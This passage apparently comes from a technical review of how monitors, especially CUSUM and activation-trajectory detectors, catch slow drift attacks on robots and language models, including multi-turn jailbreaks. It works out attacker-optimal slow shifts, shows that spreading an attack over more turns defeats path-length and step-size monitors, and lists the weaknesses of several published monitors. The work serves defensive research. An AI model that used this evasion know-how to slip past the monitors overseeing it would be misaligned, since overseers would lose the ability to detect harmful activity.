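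γ = (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1) and delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1).

The first formula gives the alarm level h, and the second then gives the delay. With γ = 10,000, this is the result:

| Shift μ | Alarm level h | Delay | Accumulated shift | Delay by the classical formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.52 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 4.01 | 605 | 61 | 1,840 |
| 0.033 | 2.15 | 2,330 | 77 | 16,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 5,640 | 56 | 184,000 |
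| 0.001 | 0.10 | 9,370 | 9 | 18 million |

Cutting the shift from 1 to 0.033 makes the detection delay about 155 times longer, but the accumulated shift grows only fivefold, to 77. Any shift smaller than 0.033 accumulates less than that before detection. For other values of γ, the maximum accumulated shift is about 0.77√γ, reached with a shift of about 3.3/√γ. An operator who makes false alarms 100 times rarer therefore lets the attacker accumulate ten times as much.

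The agent that overpays one account by $1 on each of 10,000 payments loses $10,000. If its payments normally vary around the correct amount with a standard deviation of $20, the overpayment is a shift of 0.05 standard deviations. A CUSUM tuned to this shift, with one false alarm per 10,000 payments, would stop the theft after about 1,480 payments on average, when $1,480 had been lost. If the detector were tuned to whatever constant overpayment the attacker chose, the attacker would not gain much more than $1,540 on average.

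Total damage is a good measure here because every dollar counts equally. Ramtin and colleagues also consider damage that grows as other powers of the divergence, and the maximum damage depends on the power. If harm begins only once an activation has moved far, a tiny offset does no harm however long it lasts.

Suppose an activation makes a random walk along some direction, with independent steps that have a standard deviation of 1. If each reading measures one step, the sum of the readings is the accumulated shift. An attacker who adds 0.033 to every step shifts the activation by 77 over 2,330 steps. Ordinary variation would typically shift it by about 48 in either direction over the same period, so the attacker's push is hard to distinguish from chance.

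### Tuning for an unknown shift

An operator has to tune the detector before knowing the size of the attacker's shift. The table below gives the average delay for three detectors, each with one false alarm per 10,000 independent readings. The CUSUM columns use the Brownian approximation.

| Actual shift | Threshold on single readings | CUSUM tuned to 1 | CUSUM tuned to 0.033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 305 | 15 | 66 |
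| 0.1 | 6,760 | 2,830 | 710 |
| 0.033 | 8,780 | 6,530 | 2,330 |
| 0.01 | 9,610 | 8,780 | 5,760 |
| Largest accumulated shift | 960 | 290 | 77 |

The last row covers all constant shifts of up to one standard deviation. Tuning CUSUM to the critical shift limits the accumulated total to 77, whatever size of shift the attacker chooses. But the detector is then slower, taking 66 readings instead of 15 to find a shift of one standard deviation. If 15 readings of a large shift could do serious harm, the operator would also need a faster detector.

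*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) takes a more general approach, defining a range of possible distributions before and after the change and tuning CUSUM to the pair that is hardest to tell apart. The resulting detector generally takes longer to detect the change than one designed for the true distributions, but the paper bounds the extra delay.

### Ramps that keep climbing

The theorems so far concern a constant offset, also called a step change. Zou, Liu and Wang (2009) point out in *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* that research on control charts has concentrated on step changes, although gradual drift is common in industry.

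With a ramp, the evidence accelerates. If the mean rises by c per reading, the expected evidence after n readings is about c²n³/6. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe how the theory of sequential tests, which decide between two hypotheses as data arrive, extends to evidence that grows as a power of time. The same logic suggests that a detector matched to the ramp would need roughly

n = (6 log γ / c²)^(1/3) readings.

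For a ramp of 0.005 standard deviations per token and γ = 10,000, a detector with memory takes about 130 tokens to raise an alarm, by which time the average has risen by 0.65 standard deviations. A single-token threshold with the same false alarm rate would typically take about 280 tokens, and the average would have risen by 1.4 standard deviations. If the ramp is ten times slower, the detector with memory takes 4.6 times longer, but the average rises less than half as much before the alarm.

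An attacker facing a detector with memory and a fixed reference therefore has to stop drifting while the offset is still small enough for the covert-adversary theorems to apply.

### Neighbouring tokens share their noise

All of these figures assume independent readings, which token scores are not. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 between tokens two apart, and so on. Then n tokens tell us as much about the average as

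n × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9)

independent ones. A thousand tokens carry the information of about 53.

In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's theory to dependent data. According to Tartakovsky and colleagues, under certain conditions a CUSUM whose log-likelihood ratios take earlier readings into account still has close to the shortest possible delay for large γ. The long-run evidence per reading replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the formula.

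With a correlation of 0.9, that evidence is 19 times smaller. An offset of 0.1 would take about 3,250 tokens to find instead of 605, and the largest accumulated shift would rise from 77 to about 335. If the operator ignored the correlation and used the alarm level for independent readings, a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.1 would give a false alarm roughly every 100 tokens instead of the planned 10,000.

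Correlation also gives slow drift an advantage over abrupt change, even with a fixed reference. When neighbouring scores are normally close together, a sudden jump stands out. In this example, the jump supplies as much evidence as the next 100 tokens at the new level. An attacker who reaches the same level gradually avoids most of the evidence from the jump, so the detector has to rely on the level alone.

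### The direction may be unknown

CUSUM also assumes that the operator knows what the readings will look like after the change. A probe nearly meets this condition, but with an anomaly detector the change could be in any direction.

Memory reduces the dilution that affects the Mahalanobis distance, but the detector still needs more activations than a probe that already points in the direction of the change. Suppose a detector averages n independent activations, each with 4,096 independent entries that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes n times the squared length of the average. Without a change, this score has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90.5. A constant shift of μ along any one direction adds nμ² to the mean, so raising it by three standard deviations requires nμ² to reach about 272. The probe needs nμ² to reach only 9, so it can detect the same shift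 with about one-thirtieth as many activations.

The anomaly detector therefore needs about 1,090 tokens to detect an offset of 0.5, roughly 30 times as many as the probe, which needs about 36. Without memory, the anomaly detector would have almost no chance of detecting this offset, because it adds only 0.25 to the squared distance of a single activation.

Some versions of CUSUM can detect an unknown change. One picks the change that best explains the recent readings, and another averages the likelihood ratio over many possible changes. Lai proved that the averaging version, applied to a sliding window, has close to the shortest possible detection delay when false alarms are very rare. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) notes that both approaches require a lot of computation. With thousands of possible directions, an operator would probably have to narrow the search first.

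### Conversations end

The theorems describe a stream that can run forever, but an answer or conversation may end before the evidence has built up. If the operator allows one false alarm per 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, γ is 10 million tokens. The attacker's best strategy under the theorem would then last about 2.3 million tokens, far longer than most conversations. For a detector that restarts with each conversation, the conversation's length is therefore the tighter limit.

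Lai proposed a criterion that fits this case better. The operator limits the probability of a false alarm in any window of m readings to α, instead of fixing the average time to a false alarm. The theory requires m to be at least about |log α| divided by the evidence per reading. With α = 1% and an offset of 0.1, that is about 920 independent tokens, or 17,500 tokens with a correlation of 0.9.

In a simpler calculation, an offset of 0.1 lasts for all 1,000 tokens of an answer, and the detector averages the whole answer and allows false alarms on 1% of harmless answers. If the tokens are independent, the detector catches the offset about 80% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, it catches the offset less than 6% of the time, and the offset would have to be about 0.44 to restore the 80% rate.

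An operator could carry the evidence over from one conversation to the next by the same user. This adds readings, but it also adds changes of subject, which can shift the average of harmless readings. The detector's weakest assumption is that this average is known and constant, and the drift that Lu and colleagues measured in therapy-like conversations already violates it.

Suppose the average score of a harmless conversation varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.3. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would then catch an offset of 0.1 only about 2% of the time, however long the conversation lasted. A CUSUM tuned to 0.033 would raise a false alarm after about 220 independent tokens in a harmless conversation whose subject raised the average by 0.3. The operator has to tune the CUSUM to shifts larger than this ordinary variation, or remove the variation by adjusting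 the reference for each subject.

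## What happened when the rate of drift was varied in simulated agents?

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (March 2026), Hong varied the rate of drift in simulated robots rather than language models. Drift above a certain rate set off alarms quickly, while slower drift passed as normal variation. Every drift had the same 700 steps to grow, so slower drifts were also smaller by the end. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of rate from the effect of size, which weakens it as evidence for slow drift attacks.

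### Corrupting a robot's sensors

The four robots, including the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper, ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each had learned to move by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. A second network, called a world model, predicted the robot's next sensor readings. Hong monitored the prediction error, which is the gap between these predictions and the real readings. Domberg and Schildbach (2025) had already proposed monitoring this gap in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, with an emergency stop if it exceeds a threshold.

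Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. The readings were accurate for the first 300, and then Hong added an offset that grew by a fixed amount ε at every step, up to a possible 700 × ε. Hong tested 16 values of ε, with 80 episodes per condition, so a measured detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Three types of detector used the prediction error. One measured how many standard deviations the error was above normal, one monitored its variance, and one compared it with a high percentile of normal errors. All three defined normal using data from before the drift, so their reference stayed fixed.

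### A threshold in rate or in size?

For every detector, the share of episodes with an alarm followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed low at small values of ε, then rose steeply around a threshold that Hong calls ε*. In Walker2d, ε* was about 0.002 per step after a correction for false alarms.

The threshold and the S shape appeared with all three sizes of world model that Hong tried. One likely reason is that the detectors measure errors relative to the model's normal errors. If a larger model halves both its normal error and the extra error caused by drift, the extra error is still the same number of standard deviations.

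Hong concludes that the world model determines whether the threshold exists and how sharp it is. However, a much simpler system gives a similar curve. Suppose a score has independent readings with a standard deviation of 1, an alarm sounds whenever a reading exceeds 3.72, and drift raises the mean steadily from 0 over 700 steps. If the mean ends at 0.3, about 12% of episodes contain an alarm, and more than half of those would have had a false alarm without the drift. If it ends at 1.0, about 50% of episodes contain an alarm, and if it ends at 1.8, 98% do. Detection therefore goes from rare to nearly certain with a sixfold increase in rate. Hong tested values of ε from 0.0001 to at least 0.05, a range of at least 500-fold, so a sixfold transition would look sharp.

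In this simple system, the threshold rate of drift is a threshold size divided by the time available. Walker2d's ε* of 0.002 corresponds to an offset of 1.4 at the end of the episode. If the same holds for Hong's detectors, they would detect drift at roughly a tenth of the rate in episodes with ten times as many steps of drift.

*The Price of Self-Calibration* interprets Hong's threshold differently, as the result of a monitor adapting to slow change. It illustrates this with its own simulations, which used a self-adjusting alarm threshold with a target alarm rate of 10% and a second detector that looked for an unusual alarm rate over 400 readings. The table shows how often the second detector caught ramps that stopped at 4 or 16 standard deviations.

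| Ramp per step, in standard deviations | Caught, final size 4 | Caught, final size 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 3% | 12% |
| 0.00125 | 40% | 97% |
| 0.00175 | 100% | 100% |

In these simulations, the speed of the drift mattered much more than its size. The slowest ramp usually went undetected, even when it drifted four times as far as a faster ramp that the detector always caught. This happens because the alarm threshold follows the drift. But Hong's detectors kept their original reference, so the theorems behind these simulations don't explain Hong's result.

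### Why the threshold differs between robots

Within each robot, Hong fitted a power law to the thresholds of the standard-deviation detectors:

ε* = C × z^α × W^β,

where z is the number of standard deviations needed for an alarm and W is the length of the detector's window. The exponent α describes how much a stricter alarm setting raises the threshold. If α were 1, doubling z would double the slowest drift that the detector could reliably find.

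Hong reports in the abstract that these fits explained 89% to 97% of the variation (R²) within each robot, but a single formula for all four robots explained only 45%. Ranking the robots by the world model's average error before the drift also gave the wrong order. According to Hong, the missing variable is how much the prediction error rises for each unit of drift, which depends on how the robot moves.

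The Walker2d result complicates this. Its detectors raised so many false alarms that Hong corrected the detection rates with the formula

corrected rate = (raw rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate),

setting any negative result to zero. A raw rate of 60% with a false positive rate of 20% becomes 50%, for example. After the correction, all the standard-deviation detectors had nearly the same threshold, and the power law explained only 36% of what variation remained. Hong attributes the low figure to this convergence. That is reasonable, but it also suggests that much of the apparent effect of detector settings in Walker2d came from false alarms.

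### The robot that fell before the alarm

Hopper's control system failed at nearly every rate of drift. With ε at 0.05, it collapsed within 25 steps and no detector raised an alarm. Detectors raised an alarm before the collapse only at high rates. Hong calls collapse without a prior alarm "collapse before awareness" and describes it as fundamentally unmonitorable.

This failure happened because Hopper could tolerate very little error. It fell when the offset had reached at most 1.25, so the detectors had only 25 readings from after the drift began. A detector that averages over 100 steps would still have been using mostly readings from before the drift. Stealth had little to do with the failure, since a drift of 0.05 per step is 25 times Walker2d's threshold.

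The term "unmonitorable" is also too strong, because Hong tested only detectors that read the prediction error. A simple check on the robot's height or tilt might have given an earlier warning. Hong does recommend external monitoring for fragile agents.

### Is periodic drift really undetectable?

Hong also tested drift that oscillates around zero in a sine wave. No detector found it, and Hong concludes that no monitor based on prediction error can detect periodic drift. The experiment doesn't support such a broad claim, because the periodic drift never exceeded ε and was therefore far smaller than the linear drift, which grew by ε at every step.

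| Drift | ε | Largest offset |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, used to estimate false alarms in Walker2d | 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| Linear, at Walker2d's threshold | 0.002 | 1.4 |
| Linear, in a comparison on the HalfCheetah robot | 0.01 | 7 |
| Periodic, in the same comparison | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the HalfCheetah comparison, linear drift raised the power of the prediction-error signal to about 200 times its normal level, while periodic drift left it at 0.8 times. But the linear drift reached an offset of 7, which is 700 times the periodic drift's peak of 0.01. For Walker2d, Hong treated a linear drift that reached 0.07 as close enough to no drift to estimate the false positive rate. The periodic drift in HalfCheetah peaked at one-seventh of that, although the same offset may affect one robot more than another. A fair test would have both drifts peak at 7.

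The detectors were also poorly suited to finding oscillations. If drift made the prediction error oscillate with an amplitude of 0.2 standard deviations, the error's variance would rise by only 2%, which a variance detector would almost certainly miss in 700 readings. A detector that knew the wave's period and phase could weight each reading by the wave and sum the results, giving a signal of about 3.7 standard deviations if the noise were independent.

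A narrower version of Hong's claim has better evidence. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) added random noise to a simulated agent's observations, then made successive noise values correlated without changing the noise level. In their simplest test, a detector based on prediction error had an AUROC of 0.51 for one pattern of correlation and 0.50 for another, no better than chance. Their own detector, which extracts hundreds of features from recent observations, scored 0.89 and 0.83. So prediction error can lose information about a change even when the observations still contain that information.

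Even two features can recover some of this information. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used the average of the last ten observations and a measure of how closely the latest observation resembles the others. The average responds to changes in level, and the similarity measure to changes in shape, such as a different oscillation. On one test with correlated noise, the average alone gave an AUROC of 0.80, the similarity measure 0.92, and the two together 0.96. None of these tests used a pure sine wave, but the results make it doubtful that periodic drift is undetectable in general.

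### What the study leaves open about CUSUM

Hong's main results don't include CUSUM, but Hong briefly reports in the study's limitations that it gave false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift. Hong attributes this to the prediction error's normal level changing over an episode, and calls CUSUM "fundamentally unsuited" to this signal.

The remark doesn't give the alarm level, and the false alarm rate depends heavily on it. If false alarms occur at a constant rate, a 95% chance of at least one in 1,000 steps means an average of one about every 330 steps. Cutting that chance to 1% would require raising the alarm level until false alarms averaged about one every 100,000 steps. With independent readings and a constant average, the higher level would delay detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only about 11 steps.

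Prediction errors don't meet those conditions, but operators can calibrate CUSUM on real data. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) describes a procedure that resamples normal data and adjusts the alarm level until false alarms are as rare as the operator wants. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) explains that if neighbouring readings are correlated, a common first step is to model and remove the correlation.

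Nasvytis and colleagues calibrated CUSUM on whole episodes without anomalies, aiming for a 1% false positive rate. They then applied it to the prediction errors of two simulated agents. When they made severe changes to a cart balancing a pole, CUSUM raised an alarm within three steps on average. With a robot arm, it usually raised no alarm before the episode ended at about 200 steps, even for some changes where the prediction errors had an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

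Part of the problem may be the CUSUM setup, which subtracted the average normal score from each reading but left out the usual extra allowance that pulls the total back towards zero. Over 200 independent readings, a total without that allowance would exceed 36 standard deviations in 1% of normal episodes, so the alarm level has to be at least that high. With an allowance of half a standard deviation per reading, an alarm level of about 9 standard deviations would be enough.

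*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) avoided false alarms by using a moving baseline, since the monitored agent was still learning and its prediction error kept changing even without a fault. In three runs, CUSUM raised no false alarms before Yang suddenly doubled the simulated gravity, and it detected the change 200 to 1,000 frames later. This shows that CUSUM can work on a world model's errors, at least for an abrupt change.

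The moving baseline also absorbs slow drift, as Yang intended. It averages 100 recent values, with a short lag, so during a steady ramp it trails the current value by the amount the ramp climbs in about 55 steps. Yang's CUSUM ignores the first half standard deviation of any rise above the baseline. Its total would therefore not tend to rise if the ramp were slower than about 0.009 standard deviations per value, however long the ramp lasted. Yang left gradual drift for future work.

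Neither study settles whether a well-calibrated CUSUM with a fixed reference could detect the slow drifts that Hong's detectors missed. That also depends on which score CUSUM monitors, because it can't use evidence that the score doesn't capture.

### Gradual and abrupt change of the same final size

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, provide the comparison missing from Hong's study. They trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, then magnified each change in the spacecraft's position and motion. They applied the full magnification at once in one condition, and in another they increased it to the same level over 200 steps and held it there. Each condition had 20 episodes, with 334 steps after the change began.

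| Detector | AUROC, abrupt | AUROC, gradual | Average delay, abrupt | Average delay, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.93 | 0.87 | 297 steps | 326 steps |
| Features of recent observations | 0.90 | 0.80 | 27 steps | 81 steps |

Gradual change was harder to detect, but some of this difference is unavoidable because the AUROC includes the early steps of the ramp, when the change was still small. The faster detector took three times as long to raise an alarm, but it did so at 81 steps, when the ramp was only about 40% complete.

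The prediction-error detector ranked abnormal readings best but rarely raised an alarm in time. Its threshold was the highest error in a set of normal readings. Its average delay on the gradual change was 326 steps, with an episode counted as 334 if there was no alarm, so it missed the change in most episodes. It did almost as badly on the abrupt change, so the delays were mainly due to the strict threshold rather than the speed of the change.

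CUSUM did poorly in this benchmark too, averaging an AUROC of 0.495 across nine kinds of anomaly, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to do best on sustained changes. They tested only one ramp length, so their results don't show how detection changes as drift slows further.

### From robot sensors to activations

For activation monitors, these results are most useful as a guide to designing experiments. A test of slow drift in a language model should vary the drift's rate and duration separately. It should also record when the harm occurs, because an alarm after the harm is little use even if it counts as a detection. Hong failed to predict one robot's threshold from the others, which suggests that a drift limit measured on one language model should be measured again before it is used on another.

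The thresholds don't apply to language models, because Hong added offsets directly to a robot's sensor readings, while someone using a language model can usually change its activations only through text. Hong also fixed each pattern of drift in advance, so the study doesn't measure what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

Much of the offset from a slow drift can cancel out of a world model's prediction error, which doesn't happen with a fixed probe's score. The cancellation can occur when the corrupted reading is both the model's input and the value it tries to predict. For example, if a model simply predicts that each reading will equal the last, its error reflects only the latest step of a ramp. Actual world models are more complicated, and their errors can grow once the offset takes the readings outside their training data.

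## Do gradual attacks on language models leave a trace across tokens and turns?

Monitors have caught most of the gradual attacks that researchers have tried on language models. In 2026 several groups built monitors that follow activations over tokens or turns, and the best caught around 90% of attacks in their builders' own test sets. These results are limited evidence about slow drift, because an attack can escalate gradually in its wording and still move the activations in large jumps. No published study appears to have compared how well monitors detect fast and slow attacks that reach the same endpoint.

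### Measuring movement from turn to turn

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, built a trajectory monitor, which scores how activations move as well as where they are. It records one activation at each user turn, from the last token of the conversation so far, at a single layer near the middle of the model. If vₜ is the activation at turn t, the movement since the previous turn is Δₜ = vₜ − vₜ₋₁. The monitor computes five features from these movements:

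- **Step size:** ‖Δₜ‖, the straight-line distance between the last two activations.
- **Cosine similarity:** vₜ·vₜ₋₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₋₁‖), which is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction.
- **Path length:** Cₜ = ‖Δ₂‖ + ‖Δ₃‖ + … + ‖Δₜ‖, the total distance travelled so far.
- **Acceleration:** ‖Δₜ‖ − ‖Δₜ₋₁‖, the change in step size.
- **Mean step size:** Cₜ / (t − 1).

A classifier made of 300 small decision trees takes these five numbers and the activation as input. It flags a conversation if any turn scores above 0.5.

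Kulkarni first tested the monitor on conversations written by another language model, covering six kinds of attack and four kinds of harmless conversation about similar technical subjects. Each turn was labelled benign, adversarial, or "pivoting", which meant that the user was steering towards a harmful request but had not yet made one. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, a classifier that used only the current activation caught 76.2% of attacks. Adding the five features raised this to 93.8%, with false alarms on 3.5% of harmless conversations. A classifier that used only the five features caught 89.6%.

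Kulkarni calls the pattern "adversarial restlessness". Each new phase of an attack moves the activation somewhere else, so activations travel further during attacks than during harmless conversations. In these synthetic attacks, the requests escalated gradually, but the activations' movement spiked at 2 to 14 times the level in harmless conversations, so the attacks were not slow drift in the statistical sense.

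Kulkarni also generated 329 attacks with a longer pivoting phase, averaging 6.7 turns instead of 1.9. The monitor flagged 66% to 83% of them before the first openly harmful turn, depending on the model, compared with 22% to 26% of the original attacks. The average warning time rose from 0.1–0.3 turns to 1.2–1.6 turns.

Much of this improvement could come simply from having more turns. If the monitor had the same chance of raising an alarm at every pivoting turn, going from 1.9 to 6.7 turns would raise early detection from 22–26% to roughly 58–65%. The measured rates are somewhat higher, which is reassuring because smaller steps should make each turn harder to flag. But the longer attacks were new conversations, not slowed-down copies of the originals, so their steps may not have been smaller.

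### Real conversations are harder

After training only on synthetic conversations, the monitor gave false alarms on 99.1% of harmless conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats with language models. Kulkarni then trained it on a mixture of synthetic conversations, real chats and SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn attacks. The best result, on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, was 89.4% detection with 2.4% false positives. Detection on this model varied widely by source:

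| Source | Attacks | Caught | Harmless conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 597 | 95.5% | 200 | 2.0% |
| Real chats | 166 | 55.3% | 634 | 5.4% |
| SafeDialBench | 200 | 100% | 0 | – |

The overall detection rate is high partly because only 17% of the test attacks came from real chats. The false positive rates in the table would average about 4.6% rather than 2.4%, so the two sets of figures may come from different versions of the monitor.

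Detection was worst in the longest conversations. Among real chats of more than 20 turns, the monitors for the four models caught 31% to 42% of attacks, compared with 55% to 66% for chats of 11 to 20 turns. Kulkarni suggests that long harmless conversations accumulate so much movement that an attack no longer stands out. The monitors also had lower false alarm rates on the longest chats, between 0% and 2.9%, so the threshold may be stricter in practice for long conversations, which would explain part of the fall in detection.

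These real chats are also a poor test of gradual attacks. Kulkarni counted a turn as adversarial if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the message, and on average the first flagged message came about a quarter of the way through the chat. Many of these users probably made an unacceptable request early without building up to it.

The monitor seems to have learned the particular attacks in its training data rather than a general sign of attack. When Kulkarni left SafeDialBench out of the training mixture, detection of its attacks fell from nearly 100% to zero. Monitors that used only the five movement features also transferred poorly between models.

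When Kulkarni labelled whole synthetic conversations as harmful or harmless, without marking individual turns, the false positive rate rose from 0.5–2% to 50–59%. This is probably because the classifier then learns to treat the ordinary opening turns of an attack as harmful. It is a practical problem because collections of real conversations rarely mark the turns where a user is steering towards a harmful request.

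### Why path length is a weak sign of slow drift

Path length was one of the most useful features in all four models, but it is a poor detector on its own. A simple threshold on it caught 99% to 100% of attacks in the mixed test set but also flagged 29% to 62% of harmless conversations.

Path length grows with every turn, even in a harmless conversation. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the features so that the monitor would not rely on conversation length. But path length divided by mean step size equals t − 1, so the classifier could still recover the turn number from the remaining features.

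Path length is also much more sensitive to fast changes than to slow ones. Suppose an ordinary conversation moves the activation by 10 units in a random direction at each turn, and an attack adds a total shift of 20 units at right angles to that movement.

- If the shift takes two turns, each step combines 10 units of ordinary movement with 10 units of attack. Its length is √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. The path over the two turns is 28.3 instead of 20, an increase of 8.3.
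- If the shift takes 20 turns, each step has a length of √(10² + 1²), or 10.05. The path is 201 instead of 200, an increase of 1.0.

When the attack's steps are small compared with ordinary movement, a shift of S over n turns adds approximately

S² / (2rn)

to the path, where r is the ordinary step size. Taking twice as many turns halves the extra path, even though the activation ends up just as far along the attack's direction. Kulkarni argues that more sophisticated attacks give themselves away because they accumulate more movement. That holds if the extra turns bring extra jumps, but not if they divide the same shift into smaller steps.

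Net displacement avoids this problem. A monitor can measure how far the activation has moved from its starting point along a chosen direction w of length 1:

w·(vₜ − v₁).

This measure depends only on where the conversation began and where it is now, so an attack contributes the same amount however many steps it takes. Random movement partly cancels out because steps in opposite directions offset each other.

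To compare the measures fairly, we assume that the conversation makes 20 moves whether the attack takes up two of them or all 20. We also assume that ordinary movement follows a bell curve and spreads evenly over 50 directions, one of which is the attack's. Fifty is in line with the number of main directions that Chen and colleagues found in safe activations. The table gives the attack's effect on each measure, in standard deviations of that measure's ordinary variation.

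| Measure | Shift in 2 turns | Shift over 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one step during the shift | 4.1 | 0.05 |
| Path length | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Straight-line distance from the start | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Displacement along the known direction | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Slowing the attack makes step size and path length nearly useless but has no effect on the two measures of displacement. Straight-line distance is the weaker of the two because it includes random movement in all 50 directions. The best measure, displacement along the direction that matters, requires the operator to know that direction in advance.

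These figures assume that ordinary movement builds up from turn to turn like a random walk. If the activation instead varied around a fixed position, most of that movement would cancel out, and displacement along the known direction would reach 14 standard deviations. Real conversations probably fall between the two. In the study by Lu and colleagues, position depended largely on the latest user message, which suggests much ordinary movement does not build up.

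The Assistant Axis from that study is an example of a known direction. Lu and colleagues projected whole conversations onto it in their case studies and found three common sources of drift: a single attempt to break the model's safety rules, slow escalation over a long conversation, and the subject of the conversation itself. Measuring displacement along the axis can therefore detect slow escalation, but a large displacement doesn't show that anyone is attacking the model.

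Some monitors instead check whether activations keep moving in the same direction. *NeuroFilter* (2026) applies a probe to the change in activation between turns, because a steady push in one direction may show up there even when each activation looks harmless. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), which studies multi-turn reasoning rather than attacks, measures the cosine of the angle between successive movements. A value near 1 means that the activation keeps moving the same way. In the 20-turn example, however, the slow attack would raise the average cosine from 0 to only about 0.01, because most of each step is random movement. Consistent movement is much easier to detect if its direction is known in advance.

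### Following an answer token by token

Activations can also move gradually while the model writes a single answer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked probe scores through models' written reasoning and found that scores from individual tokens swung between extremes, which makes them too noisy to follow gradual movement well. Averaging the scores of all tokens so far gave a smooth score, but each new token changed it less as the text grew longer.

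Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, use a short memory instead. They first fit two regions, one to the activations of 8,000 benign instructions and one to those of 10,000 malicious instructions. Their monitor then processes each token of an answer as follows:

1. It takes activations from eight layers and reduces each to 64 numbers.
2. For each layer, it computes the Mahalanobis distances to the centres of the benign region, d_B, and the harmful region, d_M. The risk score is r = d_B − d_M, which rises as the activation moves away from the benign region and towards the harmful one.
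3. It averages this score over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers.
4. It feeds the result, r̄ₜ, into an exponentially weighted average: pₜ = 0.2 r̄ₜ + 0.8 pₜ₋₁.
5. If pₜ stays at or above the threshold for three tokens in a row, it pauses the answer and asks a language model to judge whether the text is harmful.

*AERIC* (2026) also applies an exponentially weighted average to risk scores computed from activations during an answer.

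Both of TrajGuard's regions are fixed references, and when the score changes at a steady rate, the smoothed score lags the current one by only eight or nine tokens. The monitor is worse at detecting a small constant offset. Smoothing reduces noise only about as much as averaging 15 independent tokens would, so such an offset could last for the whole answer with little chance of an alarm.

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard on 12 kinds of attack, using 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on average.

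| Model | Without a defence | With TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 5% |

The paper's headline average defence rate of 95% is 100% minus the average attack success rate with TrajGuard in use, so it includes attacks that would have failed anyway. Compared with the undefended models, TrajGuard cut the number of successful attacks by between 87% and 96%.

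The activation monitor achieved this together with the judge. On Vicuna, the monitor alone raised the false positive rate by 18.4 percentage points, while the full system raised it by 1.0. The judge also caused some of the misses. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a safety model trained on the two hardest kinds of attack, the success rates of those attacks fell from 6–19% to 0–10%. The activation monitor was the same, so in many of those cases it must have flagged the attack and been overruled by the original judge.

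At the end of the prompt, attacks often looked like benign requests, but their average score moved gradually towards the harmful region as the model wrote. This shift began after more than 37 tokens on Llama 2 and almost immediately on Vicuna. TrajGuard usually stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but needed about 86 for the slowest kind.

In tests on Vicuna, extending the window from eight to 12 tokens also cut attack success from 5% to 3% and slightly reduced false positives. Raising an alarm after a single high score, instead of three in a row, cut attack success to 2% but added 8.9 percentage points to the false positive rate, compared with 1.5.

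One of the 12 attacks escalates over several turns. It succeeded 68% to 85% of the time without a defence, and 5% to 14% with TrajGuard. This supports the argument that a gradual attack must eventually produce activations that look harmful. But answers in these tests were limited to about 128 tokens, so the results don't show what happens when drift continues for thousands of tokens. Liu and colleagues also didn't test an adaptive attacker, and they acknowledge that one with full knowledge of the monitor might evade it.

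### When the end of an attack looks harmless

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined conversations that escalated gradually until the model gave a harmful answer. By the end, the activations for that answer were closer to those for benign examples than to those for harmful ones. When the model received only the final message, the activations formed a separate cluster.

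A probe trained to detect harm using only single messages may therefore miss the same harm at the end of a long conversation. This study compared messages with and without conversation history, so it doesn't show whether slower escalation would have had a larger effect.

This result conflicts with TrajGuard's. TrajGuard's regions also came from single instructions, yet it stopped most of the multi-turn attacks. The two studies used different attacks and measured distance differently, which may explain the disagreement. Kulkarni's monitor was trained on activations from multi-turn attacks, which avoids part of the problem, but the version without movement features still missed almost a quarter of the synthetic attacks.

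### Adding up weak evidence

CUSUM suits attacks in which each message or token looks only slightly suspicious. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a risk score for each turn of a conversation. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) applies it to the model's uncertainty about each token of a prompt. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses it to detect where an answer starts to contain made-up claims. Of these three papers, only *SafeDream* reads activations.

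| Study | What CUSUM adds up | Reads activations? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Risk score per turn | Yes | Alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the harmful answer, with 6.6% to 8.0% false positives |
| Alshaalan and Rodrigues | Uncertainty about the next token | No, output probabilities | F1 of 0.77 to 0.85 across six models |
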